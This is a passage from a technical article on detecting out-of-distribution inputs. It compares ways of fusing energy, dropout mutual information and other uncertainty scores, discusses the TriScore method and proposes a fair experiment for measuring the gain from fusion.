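| Digits | Letters | Clothing | 96.0% | 98.8% |
| Six European languages | Polish | Five other languages | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Six European languages | Tongan | Five other languages | 76.5% | 91.5% |
| Program files | Unseen malware families | More files from those families | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| Program files | Malware from Brazil | More malware from Brazil | 72.4% | 83.9% |

The digit and language experiments are the better tests because their foreign test data came from types absent from the fusion's training data. The fusion often needed only a few training examples. In the digit experiments, a random forest trained on all the scores from only ten familiar and ten foreign images had AUROCs of 95.4% to 97.8%.

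These results show that the passes contained useful information beyond the standard scores, but not that fusion beats the best single score, because Nguyen and colleagues compared one fusion with another and didn't list results for MI or entropy alone. They also didn't include energy. The gain from the angles depended on the network. When they trained the digit network with spectral normalisation, adding the angles changed the AUROC of logistic regression by only −0.1 to 0.3 points.

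Nguyen and colleagues argue that angles add information because adding a constant to every logit can change the direction of the logit vector but not the softmax. But training does not determine that constant, so the extra information may be arbitrary. For example, two passes with logits (6, 0) and (0, 6) have a cosine distance of 1. Adding 6 to every logit lowers the distance to 0.2, although the probabilities and MI stay the same. This objection applies only to the last layer, so angles in earlier layers may be more meaningful.

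### The risk of fitting to known outliers

A learned fusion can reproduce the peculiarities of its example outliers. Suppose the examples are blank or blurred images with high energy and unusually low MI. With both scores standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on familiar inputs, logistic regression might learn the combination

$$\text{energy} - 0.5 \times \text{MI}$$

A new kind of object with an energy of 1 and an MI of 3 would then get a combined score of −0.5, which is lower than the average familiar input's. Energy and MI both indicated that the object was unusual, but the fusion had given MI a negative weight, so the high MI lowered the combined score. A developer can prevent this failure by requiring both weights to be positive, though their relative sizes will still depend on the examples.

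The language experiment shows how much the choice of training examples can matter. With the three standard scores and 100 examples of each kind, the random forest had an AUROC of 76.5% when trained with examples in Tongan, but 86.2% to 87.0% when trained with examples in any of the other five languages. Each test set left out the training language, but any two test sets shared four of their five languages, so the choice of training language probably explains most of the gap.

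A fusion can also look better than it is if the test contains the same kinds of outliers, as in Ray's test of GOEN.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to avoid outliers altogether by training two general anomaly detectors only on the scores of familiar digits. The better one, an isolation forest, had AUROCs of 85.8% to 88.3% when it used all the scores. The other, a one-class support vector machine, had 19.1% to 30.7%, so it usually ranked the foreign images as more normal than the digits. These results may understate how well methods without outliers can work, because a general anomaly detector has no built-in assumption that high MI is suspicious and low MI is not, whereas a simple sum of standardised scores does.

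### Combining scores without example outliers

*TriScore* combines energy with two other tests and sets all its parameters on at most 5,000 ID images. Its boundary test estimates how little the features would have to change for the network to lose its preferred class. Let $\Delta$ be the largest logit minus the average of the next four, and $g$ the gradient of $\Delta$ with respect to the features of a late layer. The distance to the point where the lead disappears is then about

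$$\frac{|\Delta|}{\|g\|}$$

If two images both have a lead of 4 but their gradients have lengths 2 and 0.5, their distances are 2 and 8, so the first prediction is much more fragile. The score rises as the distance shrinks.

The third test uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the prediction for the original image with the predictions for a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped copy. For two predictions, this divergence has the same formula as MI with two passes. *TriScore* therefore combines energy with a measure of disagreement, but the disagreement comes from changes to the image, not from dropout.

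The detector standardises the three scores on ID data and gives more weight to whichever is most unusual for the current input. Let $z_j$ be a standardised score and $r_j$ the amount by which it exceeds a high percentile of familiar inputs, or zero if it doesn't. The combined score is

$$S = \sum_j w_j z_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{r_j/0.6}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/0.6}}$$

The threshold is the 90th percentile for energy and the 70th for the other two scores. If the scores of familiar inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the thresholds are 1.28, 0.52 and 0.52. An input with scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 3.0 exceeds only the last threshold, so the third score gets 97% of the weight and the combined score is 2.93. A plain average would be 1.5, which understates the one high score. The formula therefore works like a gradual version of the either-or rule.

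The gain from combining the scores depends on the type of shift. On standard OOD sets, ordinary energy had an average AUROC of 81.8% across four ImageNet networks, and the combined score had 82.7%. On images altered by ten adversarial attacks, energy had 61.0% and the combined score had 65.8%. The attacks changed photographs of known classes, so the larger gain is little evidence of better detection of new kinds of objects. Seven of the 15 other detectors did better on the standard sets, and the best had 87.1%.

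The gain over the best of the three tests alone is uncertain because two comparisons in the paper give different results. In one, the boundary test alone has an AUROC of 84.5% on the standard sets, which is better than the full combination. In the other, it has 76.8%, and energy is the best single test at 80.8%. On the attacked images, the combination beats the best single test in both comparisons, by 2.6 points in one and 4.6 in the other.

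Adding scores did not always help. On the attacked images, the plain average of the three scores had an AUROC of 61.9%, lower than the 63.2% for the boundary test alone in the second comparison. A logistic fusion fitted with OOD labels had 63.4%, also lower than the 65.8% of the detector that did not use OOD labels. Averaging the ranks from three existing detectors gave 66.8%, so much of the benefit may come from combining different kinds of score rather than from this particular formula.

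*TriScore* needs three forward passes and three partial backward passes per image. In a timing test on CIFAR-10, it took 65.4 seconds, compared with 26.9 for energy. That is considerable extra time for a gain of about one point on the standard sets.

### Giving the scores different jobs

A system doesn't have to merge the scores into one number. It can first use energy or feature density to reject foreign inputs, and then use the dropout passes to decide what to do with the rest:

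| First test | Dropout passes | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign | Not needed | Reject |
| Familiar | Confident and in agreement | Accept the label |
| Familiar | Similarly uncertain | Refer to a person |
| Familiar | Confident but in disagreement | Refer to a person and consider adding the labelled input to the training data |

Predictive entropy is a reasonable criterion for referral because a person may need to review an uncertain input, whether the uncertainty comes from ambiguity or missing knowledge. MI is better suited to choosing training examples, as in active learning. If some mistakes are much more serious than others, as in Toure and Stephens's test on eye disease, the referral score should account for the difference.

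The first test also matters for labelling, because MI may select pictures from an unfiltered pool that belong to none of the known classes, which would waste the labellers' time. But the test can also discard rare members of known classes, which may be the most valuable ones to label. Having a person check a random sample of the rejected inputs would show how often this happens.

When many in-distribution inputs are ambiguous, feature density from a suitable network is probably a safer first test than energy. With either test, the out-of-distribution inputs it misses go on to the second stage, which can send them to a person only if their predictions are uncertain or conflicting.

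Rejecting inputs by energy score before running dropout saves little computation if most inputs are familiar. With 10,000 inputs, 20 dropout passes and 5% rejected, the system runs the network 200,000 times instead of 210,000. Running dropout only on the 1,000 inputs with the highest entropy in the ordinary pass would cut this to 30,000 runs, but it would miss inputs for which the ordinary pass gives a confident prediction and the dropout passes disagree.

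### An experiment that would show a real gain

None of the fusions described here tests dropout MI together with energy. Nguyen and colleagues used MI without energy, *TriScore* uses energy without dropout, and Ray used neither in GOEN's final network. A fair test would need to isolate the effect of combining them:

1. Train at least five dropout networks from different random starts. For each network, compute every score from one ordinary pass and the same set of dropout passes.
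2. Divide the OOD data into types, such as similar objects, distant objects, textures and noise. Fit the fusion on all types but one, test it on the type left out, and repeat this for each type.
3. Choose the weights and any other settings without using the type left out.
4. Set every detector's threshold to flag 5% of familiar validation images. On separate test images, measure the false alarms, the share of foreign images caught and the AUROC.
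5. Resample the test images to estimate the uncertainty of the difference, and report how much it varies between networks.

The gain is the improvement over the *better* single score:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{fusion}} - \max(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{MI}},\, \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{energy}})$$

If MI has an AUROC of 87.3%, energy has 88.0% and the fusion has 89.0%, the fusion's gain is 1.0 point over energy, the better single score. The in-distribution test images should include ambiguous ones, because worse results on them may cancel the fusion's gain on out-of-distribution inputs.

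The experiment also needs a baseline that combines energy and entropy from the ordinary pass alone. If adding MI to this baseline doesn't improve detection on the types left out, the extra passes aren't worth running for OOD detection.
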